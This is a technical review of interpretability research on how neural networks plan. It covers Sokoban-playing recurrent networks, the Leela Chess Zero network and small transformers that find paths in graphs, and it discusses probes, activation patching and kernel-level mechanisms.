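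The DRC network that Bush and colleagues studied plays Sokoban on an 8×8 board with four boxes and four targets. The network receives each square as one of seven types, such as a wall, a box, or a box on a target. A small convolutional encoder turns this input into 32 numbers per square and passes them to a stack of three layers. Each layer has a memory, called its cell state, that also holds 32 numbers per square. The layer updates each square's memory by keeping some of the old values and mixing in new ones computed from that square and its immediate neighbours.

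In each round of computation, the three layers update in order. Every layer receives the encoded board again, and the first layer also receives the third layer's output from the previous round. Each layer also gets a summary of its own previous output over the whole board, which lets some information cross the board in one step. After three rounds, a final component turns the third layer's output into a score for each move and an estimate of future reward. The layers keep their memory between moves, so waiting gives the network more computation.

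After training, the network solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this network would consist of facts about individual squares, because a move in Sokoban affects only nearby squares. They chose two properties:

- *Player entry* is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, or "never".
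- *Box push* is the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Suppose the player stands in column 1 of an open row, with a box in column 2 and a target in column 5. The player will push the box three times to reach the target. Before the first push, columns 2, 3 and 4 have the box-push label "right" and the player-entry label "left", because the player will enter each from the left. If nothing else happens in the row, both labels for column 5 are "never". After the first push, both labels for column 2 also become "never".

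The researchers collected about 107,000 board positions from 3,000 levels to train linear probes, and about 26,000 from 1,000 other levels to test them. The smallest probes read the 32 activations for one square in one layer, and larger ones read a 3×3 patch. Comparison probes read the raw board instead of the activations. Most squares have the label "never", so the table gives the F1 score, averaged over the five labels, instead of accuracy.

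| Property | Squares read | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player entry | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Player entry | 3×3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push | 3×3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-square rows give the activations too much of an advantage, because a probe on one square of the raw board receives only that square's contents. The 3×3 rows are a fairer comparison, and probes on the activations still score much higher. Including the neighbouring squares roughly doubles the score on the raw board but adds little to the score on the activations, so the network seems to store each square's labels mostly at that square.

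A network could also store its plan as a list of upcoming moves in order. Bush and colleagues tested this with probes that read a whole layer and predicted the move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than the same probes given the raw board. The network apparently stores its plan as directions tied to particular squares.

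They define a plan as a sequence of actions, but the arrows show only the order of moves along one route, not which box to move first. In Sokoban, moving boxes in the wrong order can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on their own DRC network to predict which box would move next and got an F1 of 0.74, so that network contains at least some information about the order.

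### How the routes develop

The decoded arrows usually join up to form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues designed levels that made these routes easy to see, then drew the routes after successive rounds of computation. Some routes grew from a box towards a target, others grew backwards from a target, and sometimes two partial routes met in the middle. Several routes could grow in the same round.

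Routes also changed. In one level, the first route took a box down into a corridor, where it would have blocked the player's way to another box and target. Within a few rounds, a longer route had replaced it. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one of the routes then switched to a free target.

The researchers also added or removed walls after play had begun. When they added a wall across a route, the network found a way round it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept the old route in two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat a route as finished once it connects a box to a target. A procedure that kept comparing routes by length should have switched every time.

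In levels with no player, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although in some cases the routes later faded. No box can move without a player, so a network that fully predicted the consequences of its routes would have rejected all of them. Any check the network applies to its routes therefore probably depends more on the arrangement of boxes, targets and walls than on simulating each push.

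The researchers selected these examples, but they also ran two larger tests. In 1,000 levels, they made the network wait five steps before its first move. Over the 15 extra rounds, the decoded labels predicted its later behaviour with steadily increasing accuracy.

The second test used levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the entrance box straight onto its target looks attractive but seals the corridor. There were 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels at each length, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14.

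We would expect this if a route grows backwards from the far end and has to reach the entrance before it can affect the first move. The numbers would be the same if any other warning travelled slowly along the corridor. The decoded routes favour the first explanation, at least in the five examples the researchers drew, where the player's route lengthened back towards the entrance and the planned first push then changed.

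### Sending the player the long way round

Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes affect behaviour by editing them. They chose a square and a label, then added the probe's weights for that label to the square's 32 activations.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network take the long one. Half of the levels had two routes for the player, and the other half had two routes for a box. Each half contained 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight orientations. At every move, the researchers edited the network by writing "never" along the short route. They also wrote the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route until the player or box had set off along it. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with edits using random vectors of similar size for comparison.

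| Edited layer | Player's path | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The random directions did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely. These levels have only two routes to the goal, so anything that steers the network away from the short one may send it along the other. When the researchers left out the "never" labels, success fell, much more for the player's path than for the box's route. Much of the near-perfect result for the player therefore came from marking the short path "never" rather than from marking out the long one.

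Another experiment avoids this weakness because the edits improve the network's play. The researchers made 200 levels like the corridor levels, none of which the network could solve without waiting. They wrote a single arrow, either for the player stepping into the corridor or for the box at the entrance moving out of the way. At a suitable layer and strength, the arrow let the network solve levels that it otherwise failed, so it replaced the extra computation that waiting provides. The arrow for the player was highly effective in the second layer, where the arrow for the box was no better than a random direction. In the third layer, the arrow for the box worked much better. Perhaps the network detects conflicts between routes around the second layer and revises the box's route in the third.

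Bush and colleagues also followed the first 50 million moves of training, fitting new probes after every million. On 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, the versions of the network whose labels could be decoded more accurately also gained more from waiting. Many things improve early in training, so such a correlation would be easy to find. The gain from waiting also tracked how much the decoded plan improved during the wait, which is a little more persuasive.

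### Weaker effects on harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC network for about two billion moves. They trained their probes, which read all three layers, on the hardest standard set of levels. The box probe had an F1 of 0.86 and correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution in the ordinary training set is 30 steps long.

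When they edited the activations, their results differed sharply from those of Bush and colleagues:

| | Hand-made levels (Bush and colleagues) | Hard levels (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 200 levels | 24,000 moments during play |
| Edit | "never" along the short route, plus a direction on the long one | one direction on the current square, with the other labels set to zero |
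| Success | network takes the long route and solves the level | player or box moves in the chosen direction |
| Player labels | 90–99% | 7% |
| Box labels | 56–81% | 49% |

The two experiments differ in almost every way, including what counts as success, so the percentages don't measure the same thing. But the labels' order of effectiveness is also reversed. The player's labels were the more effective ones in the hand-made levels and had almost no effect in the hard ones.

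A likely reason is that the network mainly plans routes for boxes and fits the player's movements around them. Bush and colleagues suspected this because the decoded routes for boxes contained fewer mistakes. In their levels, both of the player's paths led to the same boxes, so the network could change the path without changing anything else. In a hard level, a different step by the player usually conflicts with the next push, and the plan for the boxes is still in the activations to correct it. The two studies may also label the player's movements slightly differently. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their label as the direction in which the player *leaves* a square, which Bush and colleagues found somewhat harder to decode than the direction in which the player enters it.

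The 49% for boxes includes many edits that called for a push that would have trapped a box against a wall, and the network often did not follow them. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, which raised the figure to 82.5%. Some of that rise comes simply from having three attempts. They also found that when they stopped editing, the network usually replaced the poor plan with a better one.

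The two teams also describe the network differently. Bush and colleagues call its method a parallel search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve "search" for a process that generates several plans, predicts how each will turn out and picks the best. They looked for an estimate of each plan's value in the activations and did not find one. They also never found competing plans at the same time. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down and to the right, then changed. Both descriptions fit a network that keeps one map of routes, extends it in several places at once and repairs it when routes conflict.

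### Pacing and larger boards

The network seems to walk in circles early in a level to get more time to improve this map. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. On hard levels, they compared the decoded plan at steps inside cycles with the plan at the same point in other levels. The plan had an F1 of 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. However, a bad plan has more room to improve, so some of the faster progress is to be expected.

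Two further experiments are more convincing. The researchers intervened just as a cycle was about to begin and made the network wait for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it had without the intervention for 30 steps or more. They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The networks stood still more when the penalty for it was smaller, but the total time they spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed. Training had apparently taught the networks to take extra time to compute, and they switched to the less penalized way of doing so.

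The plan representation also works on boards that the original network couldn't accept. The three recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but the component that chooses the move requires a 10×10 board, including the border of walls. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that component with probes that read the next move at every square and a simple rule that combined their outputs. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, without any retraining of the recurrent layers. Some of the solved levels had three to four times the area and number of boxes seen in training. The modified network also solved only 221 of 486 levels within the original size from the same varied collection, so board size explains only part of the failures on larger boards.

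They also tested the network on long zigzag corridors, which require no clever choices. It solved every zigzag up to 15×15 and none that were 16×16 or larger, however long it waited. A conventional route-finding program would have no such limit, so the network's way of extending routes must degrade with distance.

### Future moves in a chess network

The same question arises for Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a chess engine that combines a search program with a neural network of a very different design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It processes a position once and outputs a probability for every legal move. Its training data came from searches by an earlier version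 of Leela, so it learned to predict the results of a search.

The researchers used puzzles with a single winning line of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead. The results therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

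For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that the difference would matter mainly to more sophisticated calculations. They then ran Leela on the original position, patched in the activations for one square from the altered position, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. A move with probability *p* has log odds of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

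The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the *third* move became important. Patching it after the tenth layer reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average. In the example, Leela's choice to move the knight to g6 so depends heavily on its activations at h4, the square the rook reaches on the third move.

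### Heads that connect the moves

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, seems to carry this information back to the first move. It often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such connections in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

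Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is by a rook, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving that square through the heads for the relevant piece, except back to the square the piece came from. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

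Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. It knew where the first move would land, square *t*, and gave every square *y* the score

(U*h*ᵧ) · (V*h*ₜ),

where *h* is the list of activations for a square and U and V are matrices learned in training. The square with the highest score was its prediction for where the third move would land, and a second probe of the same form found where the piece would come from. The probe reached 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

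### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still decode them, but less accurately for moves further ahead, and the seventh seemed close to the limit.

The importance of a future square depended strongly on where the pieces landed. Patching had the largest effect when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice, and the smallest when the player's next move was to the square the opponent had just moved to. The head in layer 12 followed the same pattern and mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer mattered more in lines that didn't. The patterns seemed the same at moves one to three as further along, which suggests that the network reuses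 the same mechanisms at different depths.

Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the *other* line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. It does show that the futures of both lines matter. But the move probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one of the two favourites strengthens the other. The result would look the same if the network supported each line separately and never compared their outcomes.

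### Solutions that the network overrides

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the same tests on puzzles where Leela ranked the correct move first after an earlier layer but chose another move in its final output. They found 8,648 such difficult puzzles by reading off the move that the network would choose if it stopped after each layer.

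The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the puzzles it failed to solve. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and so did the single connection in layer 12. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. About 87% of the unsolved puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in most cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In over 60%, the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer's final step.

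The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. They changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their explanation, but the edit did more than let the network play solutions it had already found. In a broader set of puzzles, the edited network also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that the original network had solved. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a bolder network would solve more of them even if it had not worked anything out.

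The override is a mistake by the standard of Leela's own training, which taught the network to imitate a search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these positions to check whether it also preferred the safe move. On average, it gave 93% of its weight to the correct move.

### Planning or recognising patterns

In both games, researchers can decode future moves from the network's activations, and changing those activations often changes what the network does. Cruz says the chess results can't settle whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Pattern matching could also produce the same evidence.

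Suppose Leela has learned to recognise arrangements of a king, a pawn, a knight and a rook in which a sacrifice on g6 wins. The pattern would have to include whether the rook can reach h4, so the activations at h4 would matter, and some attention head would have to bring that information to g6. A probe could decode h4 as the rook's destination because that destination is part of the pattern. The network could do all this without working out the position after the pawn captures. Training on the conclusions of searches would reward such a shortcut whenever it gave the right answer.

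Some of the evidence counts against the simplest version of this account. If Leela had only memorised combinations, there would be no particular reason for the same mechanism to work at moves one to three and again at moves three to five. The experiment with the piece heads also suggests that Leela uses what a piece would do after it arrives, although the same heads probably also detect ordinary attacks. Other evidence favours the account. Look-ahead should pass through the opponent's reply, yet neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that the reply's square had an important effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. The strong dependence on which squares coincide also looks more like a set of specialised tricks than a general method.

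Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The chess evidence for the first is good, since the network represents part of a line of play. The third condition, that plans influence action, holds only in some positions. Future moves clearly affect Leela's choice in many puzzles, but in others they seem to have little effect, and in thousands more the last layers override the correct line. The evidence is weakest for the second condition, evaluation by predicted consequences. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, Leela rated its winning chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. But it gave those ratings when researchers showed it the resulting positions, so they don't show what it had predicted beforehand.

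The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban. The decoded routes cover most of a solution, they take shape over several rounds, and adding a single arrow can replace the time the network would have needed. Memorised layouts would be a poor explanation for routes that bend round a newly added wall or connect six boxes when training never had more than four. An explanation based on patterns would need small, local rules that apply repeatedly, such as one that continues a route into the next square if it is free and another that cancels a route when it meets an obstacle. Applied often enough, such rules amount to a method for building plans. The decoded arrows show only the results of the rules, so we can't tell from them whether the rules also predict consequences or just remove arrangements that usually turned out badly in training.

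## Reading a planning algorithm from a network's weights

The arrows that probes decode from a Sokoban network show how its routes develop, but not the rules the network uses to develop them. Any such rules must be in the weights, which are the same on every level. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) read many of these rules from the weights of a DRC network.

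### Channels that hold a plan

The network's three layers together output 96 numbers for every square. Each of these, taken across the whole board, forms a map called a channel. A probe combines many channels. The researchers instead looked at them one at a time and found that many have a simple meaning. In a *path channel* for "box right", a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the player will push it right. (Some channels use negative values instead, and many of the maps are shifted by a square, which the researchers corrected for.)

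| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box paths | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave each square |
| Player paths | 10 | the direction in which the player will leave each square |
| Combined paths | 29 | a mixture of several directions |
| Next move | 8 | what the player is about to do |
| Objects | 8 | mainly the targets |
| No label | 21 | unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term, covering roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term, covering roughly moves 10 to 50. This split helps when a box has to cross the same square twice. If the player will first push it right from that square and later push it down, a short-term channel can hold "right" while a long-term channel holds "down". After the first push, "down" moves to a short-term channel. The probes described earlier gave each square only one arrow, so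 they could not show both pushes.

To test whether the network's plan is stored in these channels, the researchers replaced the stored state of a group of channels with values from a single step. On medium-difficulty levels, doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap arises because there are more path channels, but disrupting a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Interventions on the box channels changed the network's moves as intended 86.3% of the time. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, edits along probe directions succeeded 49% of the time, but the tests were different.

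The labels fit some channels better than others. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the future moves of the player and boxes. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box paths and 0.48 for combined paths. Without the future moves, it fell to 0.21 and 0.23, so these channels carry information about the future. For the 21 channels without a label, adding the future moves raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40. The researchers describe those channels as not very useful, but some may hold parts of the plan in a form that nobody has worked out.

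### How kernels build a route

The weights of a convolution form a small grid called a kernel, here 3×3. At each square, the network multiplies the nine activations under the kernel by the matching weights and adds the results. The network has separate kernels for each pair of channels it connects.

Suppose all the weights in a kernel are zero except for a 1 in the middle of the left column. Every square receives the value of its left-hand neighbour, so the kernel copies the whole map one square to the right. If "box right" is active in column 2, the kernel also activates it in column 3, where the box will be after the push. Applying the kernel again extends the route to column 4.

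The real layers are more complicated, because they multiply the results of several convolutions together and have a separate memory, the cell state. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%. Doing the same to the *forget gate*, which controls how much of the memory survives, lowered it by less than 3%. Doing it to any other part of the layer left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the plan therefore passes from one round to the next through the layers' ordinary outputs, and the researchers could mostly ignore the memory.

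The network starts each route at both the box and the target. For "box right", the kernels that take the board as input activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, since a box moving right would reach the target from its left. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these segments, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Other kernels make turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to turn only where it can no longer continue straight.

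The network stops extending a route at walls, at targets and next to boxes by adding negative values that cancel the activation spilling over from the route. If a route runs into a wall, the negative value also spreads back along the route, through the same kernels that extend routes backwards. The route weakens square by square, and another can take its place.

To check this, the researchers changed negative values to positive ones of the same size. If the negative value had been weakening the route, the neighbouring square should no longer lose activation. This prediction held in 85% of cases in the long-term channels but only 49% in the short-term ones. The researchers think the second figure is low because short-term channels also use negative values for other purposes, such as competition between directions.

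Once a box has a route, the network computes where the player must go. To push a box down, the player has to stand above it, so one kernel copies the "box down" route into a "player down" channel one square higher. The player channels then extend their routes to reach the box. The next-move channels pick out the player's first step and spread it over the whole board, and the final component turns that step into an action.

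### A box with two equally short routes

Sometimes two directions are active on the same square. The short-term channels for different directions then inhibit each other until only one remains.

Suppose a box is in row 1, column 1 of an open area, and its target is in row 3, column 3. The player can push it down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. In a simplified version of the algorithm, the routes take two rounds to form (squares are given as row, column):

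| Round | Squares marked "down" | Squares marked "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1), (2,3) | (1,1), (3,2) |
| 2 | (1,1), (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) | (1,1), (1,2), (3,1), (3,2) |

Both routes are now complete, and they conflict only at (1,1), where the box is. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.52 there and "right" has 0.48. In each later round, let each activation become twice its old value minus the other's old value, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Cutting the competing connections removes the subtraction. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small lead grows:

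| Round | Down | Right | Down, connections cut | Right, connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level of this kind and found the same pattern in the real network. The two routes began with similar activations, but within two moves the slightly stronger one, which started downwards, had shut off the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't compete in this way, so the network can store a plan for later moves while it selects the next one.

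This is only one hand-made level, but it shows competing plans in the network at the same time, which the earlier study never found. Training also seems to produce this competition regularly. In this network it was in place after 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers trained four more networks from different random weights. All of them developed path channels and extension kernels, and most also had the competing connections.

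### A failure that the kernels explain

The network failed on zigzag corridors larger than 15×15 because activations in the path channels weaken as a route gets longer. On large boards, they fade out after 10 to 15 squares. Training used only small boards, so the kernels never had to extend a route further.

If that is the cause, stronger kernels should help. The researchers multiplied the weights that update the layers' outputs by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of another level that it had previously failed to solve at 30×30. With a multiplier of 1.4, the routes on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed wildly. The fix is good evidence for the account of route extension because the researchers derived it from the mechanism and did no further training.

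### How far the comparisons with ordinary search hold

The researchers have presented this work under more than one title, and some versions compare the network more closely to an ordinary planning program than others. The 2026 abstract says that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model" (a model of how actions change the state). It calls the algorithm "bidirectional" and "planning-like", and describes the weakening of blocked routes as a form of backtracking. The abstract does not mention a value function, but in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they found "sort of a value function".

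The comparison with a transition model holds for the movement of a single box. An extension kernel encodes the effect of a push, which moves the box one square further on, and the negative values at walls encode one precondition of the push. However, the kernels described so far don't compute a complete next state, which would also include the player's new position and show that the box's old square is now free for other boxes.

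The network's method differs from ordinary bidirectional search, which explores states forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until both searches reach the same state. In Sokoban, a state includes the positions of the player and all the boxes, and an empty 8×8 board with four boxes has about 38 million states. The network instead extends routes for each box separately on a map of 64 squares. This takes much less computation, but two routes that each work alone can still conflict.

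Treating boxes separately can't fully explain how these networks plan. Bush and colleagues saw their DRC network replace a route that would have blocked the player's way to another box. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied sometimes pushes one box part of the way, deals with a second box, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The researchers can't explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the player one square can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

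The comparison with a value function is the weakest. Path activations determine which route the network chooses, but they don't seem to depend on the route's length. In one test, the researchers wrote two partial routes into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the network chose the longer route, but with a third square missing from the longer route, it chose the shorter one. The network apparently chooses the route that connects first or, if both connect at the same time, the one with the higher activation. Short routes usually connect first because a convolution extends a route by only one square at a time, so the network normally appears to select for short routes.

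This result again comes from a single level, with routes that the network had not built itself, and it applies only to the choice of route. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, and training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every move. The researchers suspect that this output counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network represents route length but doesn't use it to choose between routes.

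The slides call the network a concrete example of a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that works out for itself how to achieve some goal. They define search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The two-route level fits this definition only loosely, since the network compares just two routes and mostly picks whichever connects first. The Sokoban research followed from work on a simpler network, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which solves mazes by that method without comparing routes.

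It is hard to measure with one number how much of the Sokoban network the account explains. The researchers labeled 75 of the 96 channels, but 29 of those are the vaguely defined combined paths. The clean patterns in the extension kernels appear when the researchers average over many channels, but most individual kernels do not show the ideal pattern. The researchers call their work a partial reverse-engineering.

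### A transformer that climbs a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a simpler problem and got closer to a full account. They trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, then the goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

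Finding the way down from the root requires a choice at every fork. Going up from the goal requires none, because each node has only one parent, and the network takes advantage of this. Suppose the path is 3 → 8 → 5 → 12 → 9, where 3 is the root and 9 is the goal. The network's first layer attaches each edge's parent to its child, so that the activations for 12 in the edge 5 → 12 also contain 5. It also copies the goal to the last token, where the network will predict the next step. Later layers then climb one edge each:

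| Layer | Node added at the last token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 |

Node 8 is a child of the root, so it is the right next step. The network climbs the tree using attention heads that Brinkmann and colleagues call *deduction heads*. Each head finds the edge that leads into the current node and copies that node's parent. With six layers, the network can climb at most five edges.

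The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the output of the head in layer 4 encodes only which node is three edges above the goal, so it should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. The researchers made the corresponding swaps for every head, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is a stricter test than showing that a head matters, because it would have failed if the head had also carried other information that the network needed.

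### Shortcuts for long paths

When a path has more than five edges, the network climbs from several nodes at once. It stores the extra pieces of path at tokens that are no longer needed, such as commas. The researchers call these *register tokens*. If the last token holds the path from B to the goal and a comma holds the path from A to B, a later layer can join them and climb several edges in one step. A probe could read these pieces from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the activations there with those from another tree made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away, very little difference at five, and a large difference on longer paths.

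The last two layers also use a rule of thumb that ignores the goal. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. The heads produce this preference by adding up simple contributions from the edges. Every edge raises the score of its parent node and lowers the score of its child, except that the heads skip edges leading out of the current node. If every contribution counts as one point, this gives:

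| Node | Points from edges below it | Points from the edge above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of the current node, with one child | +1 | 0 (skipped) | +1 |
| Child of the current node, leaf | 0 | 0 (skipped) | 0 |
| Node elsewhere, with one child | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Leaf elsewhere | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The rule can't choose between two children that both have children. But a 16-node tree with a very long path has few nodes left for side branches, so one of the two children is often a leaf, and the rule is usually right. Part of the network's high accuracy on long paths therefore comes from a method that would fail on bushier trees.

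The account has limits even for this small network. On long paths, deduction heads explain the first four layers but not the last two, and the researchers could not find one description of the heads in those two layers that fits every input. They trained the network on edges in random order but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. The network seemed to handle other orders similarly, using different tokens as registers.

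### Joining paths from every node

When a node can have several parents, climbing from the goal no longer determines the path. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers on such graphs, whose edges have a direction and never form a loop. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next node on a path from one to the other.

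The network learned to join paths from all nodes at once. Each node's activations store a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If node 3 is in the set for node 1, and node 5 is in the set for node 3, one layer can add 5 to the set for node 1. Joining two paths of equal length covers twice the distance, so the reach can grow to 2, 4, 8 and so on with successive layers. Deduction heads alone add only one edge per layer.

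Saparov and colleagues also developed a way to check for this algorithm on individual inputs. They changed each attention connection to see whether it mattered, then changed parts of the input to see what information the connection depended on. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of path-joining operations connected the nodes on the correct path to the output. By this measure, the algorithm explained almost every input for the trained networks and none of an untrained network's success. However, they discarded operations that did not fit the algorithm, so the test shows that the algorithm is present but, as they acknowledge, can't rule out other methods running beside it.

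The network doesn't always join the longest paths available, which helps explain where it fails. After training on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, it could manage 13 and 14 steps but no more. A network that doubled its reach at every layer would be expected to look further.

Transformers can also find paths without following edges one by one. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a network trained to predict shortest paths. The network gives each edge a position in an abstract space and uses the distances between positions to choose the next edge. Researchers therefore can't predict which of these methods a transformer uses just from knowing that it solves path-finding problems.

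### When training produces a search circuit

Small changes in training can determine whether a network learns to search. A *star graph* has several separate branches of equal length leading out from a start node, with the goal at the end of one of them. Only the first step is difficult, because each branch has just one way forward. During ordinary training, the network is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one, so it can predict every step after the first by following the only available edge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that networks trained this way on graphs with two branches chose the right one only 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers also trained the network to predict the step after next, it chose correctly 100% of the time.

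They proved why this works for a simplified two-layer transformer and the smallest star graph, which has two branches and only one node between the start and each end. In this graph, the extra prediction is the goal itself, so it trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the edge leading into the goal to identify the node before it. An eight-layer transformer showed similar attention patterns. Removing the shortcut accounts for only part of the benefit. In trees that fork at every step, where ordinary training could not rely on the shortcut, it began to work, but predicting several steps still gave better results in most settings.

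The difficulty of the training problems matters too. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained each network on star graphs of one fixed depth and rewarded only the correct first step. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five. GPT-5.4, since superseded, looked seven steps ahead after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the path back from the goal, but when it failed, its attention was spread about evenly over the branches.

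Xu and colleagues found that language models trained on problems of depth six to eight learned nothing, but models trained on depth five could often solve these deeper problems. The models could therefore carry out longer searches than they could learn from scratch. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of depths, which lets a network learn short searches first and then extend them, and these models searched much deeper. When Xu and colleagues let a model write out its steps backwards from the goal, it learned to look 20 steps ahead within 20 training updates.

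Training problems that are too hard can also lead a network to learn a shortcut. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) examines simplified transformers that decide whether two nodes are connected. A network with L layers can solve graphs with a diameter (the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes) of up to 3ᴸ edges, so one layer can handle a diameter of three. One-layer networks learned the right algorithm when the training graphs had diameters of up to three. They had trouble when the limit was two, and when it was four they began to rely on a rule of thumb for the graphs they could not solve.

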